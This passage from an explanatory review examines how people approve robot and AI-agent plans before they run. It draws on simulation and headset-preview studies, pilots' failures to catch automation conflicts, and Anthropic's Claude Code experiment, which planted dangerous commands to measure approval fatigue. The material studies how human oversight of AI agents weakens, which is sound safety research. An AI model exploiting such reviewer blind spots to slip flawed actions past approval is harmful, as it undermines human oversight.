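*SHRIMP* lets people correct a plan in words or by changing its steps and numbers directly. They can then run the corrected plan in a physics simulation that copies the real table and calculates how objects move when the robot's arms touch or drop them. If the robot releases a bowl at the edge of a box, for example, the simulation shows whether the bowl falls in or slides off. When they are satisfied, they run the plan on the real arms.

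The researchers had 35 people use three versions of the interface, in varying order, to find out what the plan display contributed. Each person had one task (setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing up) and up to ten minutes to plan it with each version. In the "No-Plan" version, they typed requests and watched the simulation but saw no steps. "Plan-Only" added the high-level steps. "Plan+Edit" let them open up the low-level steps, step through the simulation, and edit the plan by hand.

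People reported more control when they saw the full plan than when they saw no plan (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale), and they rated the robot as more transparent (4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Both differences were statistically significant, but neither was large. Seeing only the high-level steps gave no significant gain over seeing no plan.

The paper concludes that people need both to see the full plan and to interact with it. The data don't firmly support this, because the full version did not score significantly higher than the high-level plan on either measure. The high-level plan may have helped slightly, but too little for a study of 35 people to detect. The full version also added detail, step-by-step playback and editing together, so it is unclear from the scores which of them made the difference. In their comments, 22 participants said the full version's features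 gave them more control, and one said entering a position was easier than describing it.

The added control also took more effort. Perceived task load, where higher is worse, rose from 29.92 with the high-level plan to 37.86 with the full version. On average, people revised their plans 6.88 times with the full version, compared with 3.80 with the high-level plan, and ran the simulation 7.61 times instead of 4.31. The increase in load was significant only for clearing the table, which was the easiest task. One participant found the extra features unnecessary there because the positions were already correct. Fetching a mug of tea is at least as simple, so a household robot should probably show a short list first and let the person open the details if something looks odd.

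None of these scores measure whether people made the right decision. In the questionnaire on control, participants responded to statements such as "The system let me do things my own way." A person can agree with that and still approve a plan that puts the mug on the rim of the table. The closest measure to an objective outcome was task success, scored from 0 to 3, which did not differ significantly between the versions. Testing whether people reject bad plans requires experiments in which the researchers know which plans contain errors, but the researchers in this study did not plant any.

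All three versions included the simulation. People in the No-Plan condition had no steps to read, but they could still watch a virtual arm drop a cup. The study therefore doesn't show how much the simulation helped either.

Six participants reported that similar requests produced different plans. Someone who rewords a request to fix one step may therefore get a plan in which other steps have changed too, and would have to recheck details they had already checked, such as the destination. Editing a single number by hand avoids much of this problem, provided that the software doesn't replace the number in a later repair.

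### Motion previews in the real room

A simulation on a screen shows a copy of the room, while augmented or mixed reality uses a headset or phone to draw the planned motion over the real room, so the person can see how close the arm will come to a real glass. *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) describes a complete approval loop built this way. The user drags a virtual gripper to where the real one should end up, and planning software works out a path. The headset shows the path as a trail of virtual arms. If the user says "move", the real arm follows the path.

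They also tested how well people judged such previews by asking 32 people to decide whether each of 14 arm motions would hit blocks on a table. Half of the motions did, but the participants weren't told the proportion. Each person judged the same motions with the headset, with a 3D view on a monitor, and by watching the real arm move with a stop button in hand.

| What people used | Correct judgements | Average time per motion |
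|---|---|---|
| Headset preview | 76% | 12.0 seconds |
| Monitor preview | 66% | 19.4 seconds |
| Watching the real arm | 60% | Not comparable |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the headset than with the monitor or when watching the real arm, but they were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than when watching the arm. Everyone watched the arm first, so practice may account for some of the headset's lead over watching the arm. It can't explain the lead over the monitor, because half the participants used the monitor last. Accuracy with the headset was about halfway between guessing, which would have given 50%, and perfect judgement.

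Participants still answered wrong about one time in four, on a much narrower question than whether to approve a plan. They knew they were looking for collisions and had nothing else to check. But the blocks were deliberately hard to see from any single position, and the headset was an early one. Someone checking a mug's path across a nearly empty table would presumably do better.

Phones can show previews too. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot’s Eyes* reports a study in which 58 people saw a mobile robot's destination, route and safety zone through a smartphone overlay. They averaged 86.5% on questions about obstacles, goals and where it would be safe to stand. The account describes no comparison group without the overlay, so it's unclear how much the overlay helped. A route across a floor is also easier to judge than the path of an arm, because the arm's elbow can hit things while the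 gripper stays clear.

Drawing the whole arm shows where the elbow goes, but it can block the view. In a six-person pilot reported in *ReachVox* (2025), semi-transparent copies of the robot along its path helped people judge how much space it would take up, but cluttered the scene so badly that the researchers dropped them from the main study. Rosen and colleagues spaced their virtual arms out after finding in early tests that people had to watch an animated version several times.

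A preview can also let the person add information the robot lacks. In *ERUPT* (2025), the user can place virtual obstacles in the room, inspect the path the planner then produces, and run it on the real robot. In the kitchen, a parent could put a virtual box around a child's chair and check that the mug's path stays outside it.

All of these previews depend on software planning the motion before it starts, which many learned policies don't do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes using a headset to show such a policy's next movements, because depth is hard to judge on a flat screen. Each preview covers 30 actions at 20 per second, or one and a half seconds of movement, and the policy replaces it after half a second. A one-minute trip with the mug would involve about 120 previews, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Instead, the robot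 keeps moving while the person watches and takes over if the next movement looks wrong.

### How a preview can differ from the real run

The most avoidable difference between the approved path and the executed one arises when the robot plans again after approval. Rosen and colleagues used a planner with a random element and noted that it would be very unlikely to produce the same path twice. With such a planner, the arm could pass an obstacle on a different side from the one the person approved. Storing the approved path and replaying it avoids this.

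The preview can also misrepresent a stored path. *ROS2MR* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) converts planned motions into a format that a headset can play back at 30 frames per second. When the plan included joint speeds, the conversion was almost exact. When it listed only a few widely spaced positions without speeds, the typical error rose to 0.85 degrees. On an arm 85 centimetres long, that error in the base joint alone would put the gripper about 13 millimetres from where the preview showed it. The conversion also shifted the timing of some gripper openings and closings to the nearest frame. The headset then has to line up its picture with the room, and Rosen and colleagues noticed that this alignment drifted by several centimetres over long periods of use. A mug that clears the edge of a shelf by two centimetres in the preview might therefore hit it.

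Physics simulations have further sources of error. Their starting scene comes from a camera, and in the *SHRIMP* study the object tracking was so sensitive to light that the researchers had to keep adjusting the window blinds. The simulated and real arms used the same control software, but the simulation updated about 200 times a second and the real arms 1,000 times, so the developers tuned the simulation's settings to compensate. The real grippers did not accept direct torque commands, so the software could only approximate the simulated torque. The team also chose each object's grasp points by hand. A household robot would have to find the grasp points on an unfamiliar mug itself, and a simulation that assumed a perfect hold on the handle would make the approver too confident in the plan.

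NASA's engineers had hours to run the Mars drive through a virtual rover, and the landscape was unlikely to change much in that time. A kitchen can change while the person is reviewing the preview. StellarEdge AI avoids this problem by pausing its simulated world during the review, so the robot always starts from the state shown in the preview. In a real kitchen, which can't be paused, someone might nudge the mug three centimetres while the person is deciding. A robot that replays the approved path exactly may then miss the mug or knock it over.

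Even if nothing has moved, a motion preview does not show the forces involved. *RoboPocket* (2026) draws a learned policy's predicted path on a phone and notes that its cues show the intended movement but not the contact forces. The preview would look the same whether the mug's handle was dry or wet, but a wet handle might slip out of the gripper halfway to the table.

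## How well people find the faults in a plan

Few experiments have shown people robot task plans with known faults and counted how many of the plans they rejected. The closest evidence comes from airline pilots, who have worked with automated proposals for decades, and from people who supervise software agents. Like someone approving a robot's plan, both groups read what a machine is about to do and stop it if something is wrong.

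### What pilots miss when they give consent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots' consent is as informed as advocates of management by consent said it must be. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, either in the instruction or in the way the aircraft's automation carried it out. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

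*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes the two types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way. The pilots in the 2001 study were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

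A robot's plan can have the wrong goal, such as taking tea to the desk when the person is at the table. It can also have the right goal but include a harmful extra step, such as moving a fruit bowl onto a hot stove to make room for the mug. A person reading the second plan looks for the mug and the table, finds both, and has little reason to wonder what else the robot will do.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains the pilots' errors in a similar way. In highly automated cockpits, pilots have moved from scanning all the instruments to checking the ones that would confirm what they expect. On some aircraft, entering a new landing runway makes the flight computer delete every altitude restriction on the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control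 still expects the aircraft to obey the restrictions. Pilots often miss the deletion because they don't check for it. A person at home could miss a similar change in a robot's plan. If they ask for tea in a mug with a lid, then change the destination from the table to the sofa, the language model might write a new plan with the right destination but an open mug.

People may miss a fault even when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson reviews, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page they needed to detect an error still missed it. Olson blames the page's layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A robot plan that lists arm positions as coordinates would have much the same problem.

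Distrust of automation does not always help people detect problems. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots' low trust in the automation and high trust in air traffic control both contributed to poor detection of conflicts. Olson attributes the missed conflicts to the automation's poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Telling people to distrust their robot may therefore achieve little unless they also know what to look for.

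### How a suggested plan steers the person judging it

A finished plan can also affect how carefully a person considers the alternatives. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots sketched routes themselves, and the computer worked out the fuel and time. Another ten could also set limits, such as no turbulence, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case.

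In the third of the four cases, the computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that could have grown and merged. A western route was safer.

| Tools | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
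| Automatic suggestions | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With groups this small, the difference between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance. If the tools had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 30% of the time.

Nine out of ten pilots who received automatic suggestions worked out alternatives, so they did not accept the suggestions blindly. Several plotted a western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on the last third. They then mistakenly went back to the computer's route without considering that the forecast might be wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

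The first case gave clearer statistical evidence. The computer's route passed fairly close to a storm, and nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups with computer suggestions chose it. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, only two chose the same one, while six stayed further from the storm. All of these routes were reasonable. The pilots who sketched had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the turn near the storm, which led them to consider that the storm might move. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and saw that it avoided the storm. Layton and colleagues admit that they had not predicted this difference because they, too, had overlooked the uncertainty in that forecast.

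Approving a finished plan can remove the moments when a person would have noticed a problem. Someone carrying tea to the table has to decide where to put it down, and may see the toddler's chair while deciding. A reviewer who reads the step "put the tea down" doesn't have to choose a spot, so may not think of the chair.

### Which faults a plan reveals

The table below sorts five faults roughly from the most to the least visible in a written plan. No experiment has measured all five with robot plans, so the last column gives the closest match from aviation.

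| Fault | In the kitchen | What the approver can see | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or order | The robot fetches the coffee, or goes to the table before picking up the mug | The error is in the list | Pilots detected wrong goals better than faulty implementation |
| Missing step | The plan never puts the mug down | Nothing, unless the person notices the gap | Pilots were less likely to miss automation that did too little than automation that did too much |
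| Bad parameter | The mug ends up one centimetre from the table's edge | A number, if the display includes it | Nearly 25% of pilots who opened the right page missed an error |
| Unstated side effect | The robot moves the fruit bowl onto the stove | Nothing in the text, though a simulation may show it | Pilots were most likely to miss conflicts in which the automation did more than they expected |
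| False assumption about the scene | The plan assumes a clear floor, but a child is playing there | Nothing in the plan, so the person has to look at the room | Four out of ten pilots accepted a suggested route that relied too heavily on a forecast |

People seem to do best when the error is in the text and contradicts something they already have in mind, such as which drink they asked for. They seem to do worse when they have to imagine what the plan leaves out. But people can also miss a goal that is obviously wrong. Olson describes a system that automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer. Pilots using it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to fix what they assumed was a faulty autopilot.

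Software can catch some faults before a person sees the plan. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (2023) sorted failed robot programs into those that crashed or timed out, those that attempted an impossible action, and those that ran normally but did not complete the task. Depending on the language model, 34% to 81% of the impossible actions involved places or objects that did not exist. A simulator could detect these because it had a list of the places and objects that did exist. Software needs a precise statement of what the person wanted to detect a program that runs normally but does the wrong thing, and in a home often only the person who made the request knows what they wanted.

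Language models can also ignore facts that people have given them. *Forgetful Large Language Models* (2023) found that models writing robot programs did not treat information in their instructions as hard fact, which led to errors when the programs ran. Repeating the constraints in the request notably reduced these errors, and newer models may make fewer of them. An approver who has told the robot that the blue mug is cracked may assume the plan accounts for this and not check which mug it uses.

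### Plausible plans from language models

People also struggle with the plans that language models write for software. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people using a language model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers looked at how the results changed when people took part in the planning and the execution.

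Taking part helped people fix imperfect plans and correct errors during execution, but it did not help them judge when to trust the results. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. This is especially a problem with language models, which can write a faulty plan as fluently as a correct one. An approver who takes clear writing as a sign of quality will miss the error in a tidy plan that has the robot fetch the wrong mug.

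The nearest robot studies measure how well people fix errors rather than how well they find them. In *Enhancing Non-Expert User Interaction with Robots*, Darboven, Takamido and Ota (2024) had four people with no programming experience fix errors in a simulated arm's attempts to move a box. The interface showed the task as a short diagram, marked the failed step in red and suggested remedies, such as dragging the arm to a new position. The novices succeeded in 15 out of 16 attempts. None succeeded when they had to fix the same tasks by writing code, even with full access to online help.

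This very small study suggests that a good interface can help novices recover from an error, but the software had already found the error for them. *Cocobo* (2024) and Alchemist, two systems that *SHRIMP* cites, let users write and modify robot behaviours through natural language, code or diagrams. Approvers need a different skill from getting a robot program to work. They have to spot a fault in a program that already appears to work, usually without a red box to show them where to look.

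### What repeated approval does to attention

A household robot might ask for approval several times a day, and nearly every plan it shows could be fine. People may then miss faults because of automation bias or habituation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it, and it can occur with the first plan a person sees. Habituation builds up gradually, as people pay less and less attention to repeated prompts.

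The best figures on repeated approval come from software, not robots. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stopped paying close attention to the requests ("approval fatigue") as a result. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users review carelessly, because most commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many.

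Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits habituation, although some of it could reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few. But habituation cannot explain why people missed 83% of dangerous commands early on. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated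 check, so it had an interest in showing that people performed poorly.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This is encouraging for robots, because a task plan is more like a Claude Code plan than an individual request. But nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were faulty. Someone might reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. The high rejection rate shows that people are making choices, but it does not measure how many faulty plans they accept.

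Many people also avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched to a mode that skips permission requests or turned them off for shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips requests. Many robot owners would probably use a similar setting, especially for routine jobs like fetching tea.

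### How many flawed plans get through

The effect of missed faults is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of all plans is flawed, and reviewers catch a share d of those. The share of all plans that are flawed and run anyway is then:

q × (1 − d)

Human raters judged that 16% of SayCan's plans could not achieve their instruction. If q is that 16% and reviewers catch 60% of flawed plans (d, a purely illustrative figure), then 0.16 × 0.40, or 6.4%, of all plans still run with a fault, which is about one in 16.

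Reviewers also reject some good plans. If they wrongly reject 10% of them, every 100 plans divide as follows.

| | Flawed plans | Good plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 9.6 | 8.4 | 18.0 |
| Approved | 6.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| Total | 16.0 | 84.0 | 100.0 |

In this example, nearly half of all rejections are mistakes. The approval step may still be worthwhile, because rejecting a good plan may waste only a minute, while approving a flawed one could let the robot spill hot tea on someone. If the system writes a new plan after each rejection, and the new plan is just as likely to be flawed, the person has to read 122 plans to complete 100 requests. About 7.8 of those requests end with a flawed plan running, rather than 6.4, because the replacement plans can also be flawed.

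With a better planner, fewer flawed plans run, but a larger share of rejections are mistakes. If only 2% of plans are flawed and the reviewer is as accurate as before, 0.8% of all plans run with a fault and 89% of rejections are mistakes. A person who keeps stopping the robot by mistake may start approving everything, which would lower the detection rate d. If d fell to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for software commands, 1.7% of all plans would run with a fault, about twice as many. If 16% of plans were flawed, as in the original case, the same detection rate would mean 13.8% of all plans ran with a fault.

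A single value for d also hides differences between faults. Suppose half of the flawed plans contain an obvious fault, such as the wrong drink, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half contain a hidden fault, such as a side effect, and reviewers catch 30%. The average catch rate is 60%, but seven out of eight flawed plans that run contain a hidden fault.

Automated checks can lower d, the share of flawed plans that a person catches, even when people are just as careful. Suppose software fixes three-quarters of the obvious errors in this example before the person sees the plans. The share of plans that run with faults drops from 6.4% to 5.8%, but the person catches only 42% of the remaining flawed plans, because most of them contain hidden faults. A developer who measured d before adding the checks would therefore overestimate how much protection the person adds afterwards.

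### Ways to raise the detection rate

Supporters of approval gates can argue that d is not fixed, because designers can improve the display, let people edit the plan, ask for approval less often, and train people to review plans. The studies support parts of this argument, but none shows that these changes would make detection reliable.

Better displays are among the best-supported ways to help people find faults. The headset previews that Rosen and colleagues tested made people better at spotting collisions, though still far from reliable. The cluttered flight computer page suggests that a clearer layout would help too. But added information can also mislead. Some of the pilots that Layton and colleagues tested used the forecast weather map to plan the start of a flight, apparently unaware that it did not show current conditions. A robot display that mixes the current scene with a predicted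 one could cause the same confusion, so it should clearly label each.

Editing gets people to think about the plan, but it can also introduce errors. In Layton and colleagues' second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes flew south, into headwinds, while almost all the pilots with computer suggestions took the faster northern route. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. In a study by He and colleagues, people's involvement sometimes made the agent's plans worse. Taking part in planning and execution was also mentally demanding and reduced people's confidence in their decisions.

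It may be better for a household robot to ask people to make only the most important choices. Before showing its plan for the tea, the robot could ask, "Where should I put it?" and let the person point to a spot on the table. The person would not have to plan the arm's movements, but choosing a spot would prompt them to look at the table and perhaps notice the toddler, much as sketching led pilots to look closely at the storm. This follows from what Layton and colleagues observed, but no study has tested it with robot plans.

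Asking less often should reduce habituation. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught more than three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts, but even early on they missed most of them. One approval per task is also easier to take seriously than one per step, but it has to cover everything the robot does afterwards. A robot that asks only about risky tasks would save the person's attention for them, provided it can identify them.

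The case for training is weaker, at least if training means general experience. Layton and colleagues' pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and the researchers found no apparent link between experience and performance. Olson and Sarter's participants were also qualified pilots, and Anthropic's were professional testers. Practice aimed at specific faults might work better. People could learn to check every plan by asking what else the robot might move, or whether anything in the room has changed. A short list of questions is easier to remember than a course in robotics, and these questions cover the faults that people seem most likely to miss.

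Robot developers could use Anthropic's method to measure whether any of this works. With the user's consent, the robot could occasionally display a plan with a known fault, which the software would never carry out. If the user approved the plan, the robot would show them the fault. The developer would learn how often people catch each type of fault, and users would get practice at finding them. But too many test plans would annoy people, and someone who learned that a faulty plan was probably a test might take real faults less seriously.

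## From approved steps to motions in robots built from separate skills

Suppose the person reads the tea plan carefully and approves it, and the plan is correct. The robot now has four steps but no motion to carry out. "Pick up the mug" doesn't specify where the fingers go, how the arm gets there, or what the tea passes over once it leaves the counter. In many robots, separate pieces of software decide these details one after another, so we can see what each one adds to the approved steps.

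### From the words to a closed gripper

Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, describe a current robot of this kind. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, turns an instruction into a goal such as "crackers on the tray". A planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. TiPToP has no approval gate, but its action lists are useful here because they mark every undecided value with a question mark. For the mug, two entries would look like this:

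```
MoveFree(q0, ?q1, ?τ1)
Pick(mug, ?g, p0, ?q1)
```

The arm starts at joint positions q0 and the mug is at p0. The software still has to find a grasp (?g), the joint positions for that grasp (?q1), and a trajectory that moves the arm to those positions (?τ1).

| Stage | What "pick up the mug" fixes | What software chooses after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find the object | It has to be a mug | Which mug, where it is, and what shape it has |
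| Choose a grasp | Nothing | Handle, body or rim, and the angle of the hand |
| Solve for joint positions | Nothing | Where the elbow and the rest of the arm go |
| Compute a trajectory | The arm has to reach the mug and lift it | The path, the speed, and the distance from everything else |
| Close the gripper | The robot has to end up holding the mug | When to close, and how hard to squeeze |

TiPToP starts with one pair of images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The vision-language model names the objects and draws a box around each, while other models trace their outlines and estimate depth. The software then builds a solid shape for every object. By default this is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses the object, so a mug's hollow and the gap in its handle would be filled in.

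Another model generates grasps across the whole scene, and the software assigns each one to the nearest object. The planner tries a large batch of grasps and joint positions at once, adjusting them until enough are reachable and free of collisions. The arm in the main experiments has seven joints, one more than it needs to place its hand at a given position and angle, so the elbow can be in many positions for the same grasp. A motion planner then computes a timed path, which a controller follows to within five millimetres. The gripper command is either open or closed, so neither the plan nor the planner sets the force on the mug.

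The planner can also add whole actions. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a drinks can blocked every grasp on a packet of crackers, so the planner chose a longer sequence that moved the can first. Similarly, a robot told to pick up a mug might first move a full glass. A person who approved the plan before this search would not have seen that action.

The distance the robot keeps from other objects isn't fixed either. The filled-in shapes are often larger than the real objects, so the planner can predict collisions that wouldn't happen. Shen and colleagues therefore had the planner try again with progressively looser collision limits. That seems reasonable for packets of snacks, but a person might prefer that a robot carrying hot tea give up and report the failure.

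In the real-world scenes that Shen and colleagues timed, perception and planning took 7 to about 20 seconds, and the arm did not move until both were finished. A designer could therefore put the approval gate after the trajectory is planned and show the person a preview of the motion. If the gate comes right after the task plan, the person approves only what is in the middle column of the table.

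### Two ways to pick up the same mug

Suppose a child is kneeling on a stool at the counter, with one arm resting between the robot and the mug. The robot grips the mug and has to bring it close to its body before driving off. It could lift the mug 20 centimetres and pull it straight back over the child's arm, or move it sideways until it is clear of the stool and then back. Both motions start and end in the same place without touching anything, and both correctly carry out "pick up the mug", but a parent would immediately refuse the first one.

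An ordinary motion planner would probably choose the shorter path. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, simulated a similar case with a cup of water and a laptop. A planner that avoided collisions and favoured short paths moved the gripper 0.68 metres and took the cup directly over the laptop. When the researchers added a penalty for carrying water near things it could damage, the planner went around the laptop, and the path grew to 0.91 metres. The peak risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.999 to 0.691, but the cup still passed through places that people had marked as fairly risky.

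Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, found a similar gap on a real robot arm. A person steered the arm remotely, and software altered any command that would have caused a collision. With an empty gripper, this removed every violation of the safety rules. With a cup of water in the gripper and a laptop and books on the table, the arm still spent 42% of the time breaking a common-sense rule, such as not holding water above a laptop, compared with 59% without the software. These are averages over only five runs with a human steering, but they show that collision checking does little to prevent spills.

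People also differ in what they want from a motion. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes a robot that carries coffee and balances the length of its route against the coffee's height above the table and its distance from the person. The person corrects these choices by pushing the robot's arm while it moves. In one example, four pushes taught the robot to keep the coffee away from a laptop. Someone approving a four-line plan has no equivalent way to express such preferences before the robot starts.

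A fixed template still allows many different motions. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated demonstrations for household tasks from one template per type of task, varying the grasp, the approach, the lift height and the planner's starting point. They discarded any run that failed or broke a safety rule, because following the template did not guarantee a safe motion.

### HAMMR asks for approval before it reads the camera

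HAMMR, presented at the AAMAS 2026 conference on autonomous agents, is one of the few systems built around an approval gate. It divides the work among four software agents, and only the planner runs before approval.

1. The planner uses the wording of the request to assign it to a category, each with its own motion template. The template for picking something up is to open the gripper, approach the object, grasp it, keep the gripper closed and move to the target.
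2. The planner fills in the template and gives a reason for each step. For example, it might plan to stop 15 centimetres above the object so that the descent is free of collisions.
3. It adds a risk label. Tasks without grasping are low risk, tasks with one object are medium, and tasks with several objects whose state the robot has to track are high.
4. The person can ask for changes to values such as the approach height. The system checks each change and updates the plan, then waits for approval.
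5. After approval, the sensing agent reads the camera, the perception agent works out where the objects are, and the motion agent moves the arm. The motion agent stops at once if something fails.

The planner can't use any tools until the person approves the plan, so it can't start the arm early. It also can't look at the scene, which makes its reasons and risk labels less reliable. If a shelf is 12 centimetres above the mug, the arm can't stop 15 centimetres above the mug, and the reason given for that step is wrong. A person standing at the counter might notice this, but a supervisor in another room would not.

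The risk labels reflect how complicated a task is more than how much harm it could do. Handling a mug of hot tea next to a child would be medium risk, the same as handling a red cube on an empty table. Pushing a button is low risk even if the button turns on a stove. The labels would matter more in the factory Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo envisage, where routine low-risk actions run without review, although elsewhere they describe approval as mandatory.

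A planner could have access to the camera but not the arm. It could then specify which mug the plan refers to, check the space above that mug, and perhaps mention the child. The laboratory robot in *Representation Handoffs* already starts planning from a list of detected objects.

Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo tested HAMMR in simulation, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the language model.

| Task | Successful trials | Cause of the failures |
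|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 15 of 15 | No failures |
| Push a button | 15 of 15 | No failures |
| Pick up and lift an object | 12 of 15 | Misaligned grasp |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 12 of 15 | Errors in perception |
| Stack blocks | 13 of 15 | Unstable placement |
| All tasks | 67 of 75 (89%) | Perception and motion |

Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo attribute none of the eight failures to planning. This isn't very surprising, because the templates supply the steps in the right order and the tasks fit the templates. Even a perfect approver therefore could not have prevented any of the failures by rejecting a bad plan. They don't report how often a person edited or refused a plan.

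### How often robots fail at correct plans

SayCan provides the best-known older measurements. Ahn and colleagues had three raters judge the plans and three people watch the robot and judge whether it had achieved each task. A plan or task counted as successful if at least two of the three judged it so.

| Test | Correct plans | Successful executions |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, 101 instructions | 84% | 74% |
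| Real kitchen, 101 instructions | 81% | 60% |
| Real kitchen, 15 structured instructions | 93% | 47% |
| Drawer tasks, 21 instructions | 100% | 33% |

The structured instructions spelled out the task, such as moving the rice chips to the far counter. In the real kitchen, 14 of the 15 plans (93%) were correct, but the robot completed only seven of the tasks (47%). In the mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, 93% of the plans were also correct, and the robot completed 87% of the tasks. Someone reading the plans could not have told from their quality that the robot was much more likely to fail in the real kitchen. Ahn and colleagues attribute the failures in the drawer tasks to the learned skills that the robot had to run one after another.

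These results date from 2022. Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, separate the two kinds of failure on a low-cost real arm that moved coloured blocks. They compared four methods on six tasks, with ten attempts at each. All four used the same vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to propose plans and the same skills to carry them out, but they checked the plans differently:

- VLM-Only runs the model's first plan without checking it.
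- Diffusion-WM generates images of the expected results, which the model uses to reconsider its plan.
- RLA-WM predicts the results as image features, which are numerical descriptions of what the camera would see. A critic, another learned model, scores the predictions against the goal.
- Verify2Act also uses predicted features and a critic, but its predictor links the words of each action to parts of the image and keeps a memory of earlier frames.

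| Method | Correct plans | Task success | Planning failures | Execution failures | Steps that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-Only | 93.3% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 69.2% |
| Diffusion-WM | 93.3% | 46.7% | 6.7% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| RLA-WM | 95.0% | 61.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 73.0% |
| Verify2Act | 100% | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 82.5% |

Successes and failures in the VLM-Only row add up to 103.3%, so at least one of its figures must be slightly wrong, but the pattern is still clear. A perfect human approver of the VLM-Only robot's plans would have stopped four wrong plans out of 60, and about 25 correct plans would still have failed after approval.

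Verify2Act succeeded 30 percentage points more often than VLM-Only, but eliminating planning failures can account for only about seven of those points. The rest comes from fewer grasping and placing errors, even though both methods used the same skills. Verify2Act may have picked plans that were easier to carry out, or the difference in errors may be due to chance.

Verify2Act's check also does not cover the arm's path. Eze and Crick trained the predictor on a simulation that moves each block to its new position without modelling the arm. A plan could therefore pass the check even if the arm would carry a block over someone's hand.

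Other recent systems also fail mostly after the plan is made. In *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (2026), a real robot picking objects from a cluttered table had a correct plan every time and failed only because of motion planning and camera calibration. *UniManip* (2026) reports failed grasps in 16% of all trials and motion errors in 10%. Of the 55 failures that Shen and colleagues traced in 173 trials of TiPToP, 31 came from grasping, 13 from inaccurate object shapes, six from the vision-language model, and five from the planner running out of time. A person reading the plan might have caught some of the six vision-language model failures, if the wrong label or object appeared in the text.

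Improving the software can also move failures to a worse point in the task. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) sorted the failures of robot programs written by language models. After two rounds of feedback, the share of failures from perception fell from 11% to 7%, while the share from placing objects rose from 31% to 39%. Failing to place the mug is worse than failing to see it, because by then the robot has lifted the hot tea off the counter and is holding it near the person who asked for it.

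### How step failures add up

Even reliable steps produce an unreliable plan if there are enough of them. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability:

pⁿ

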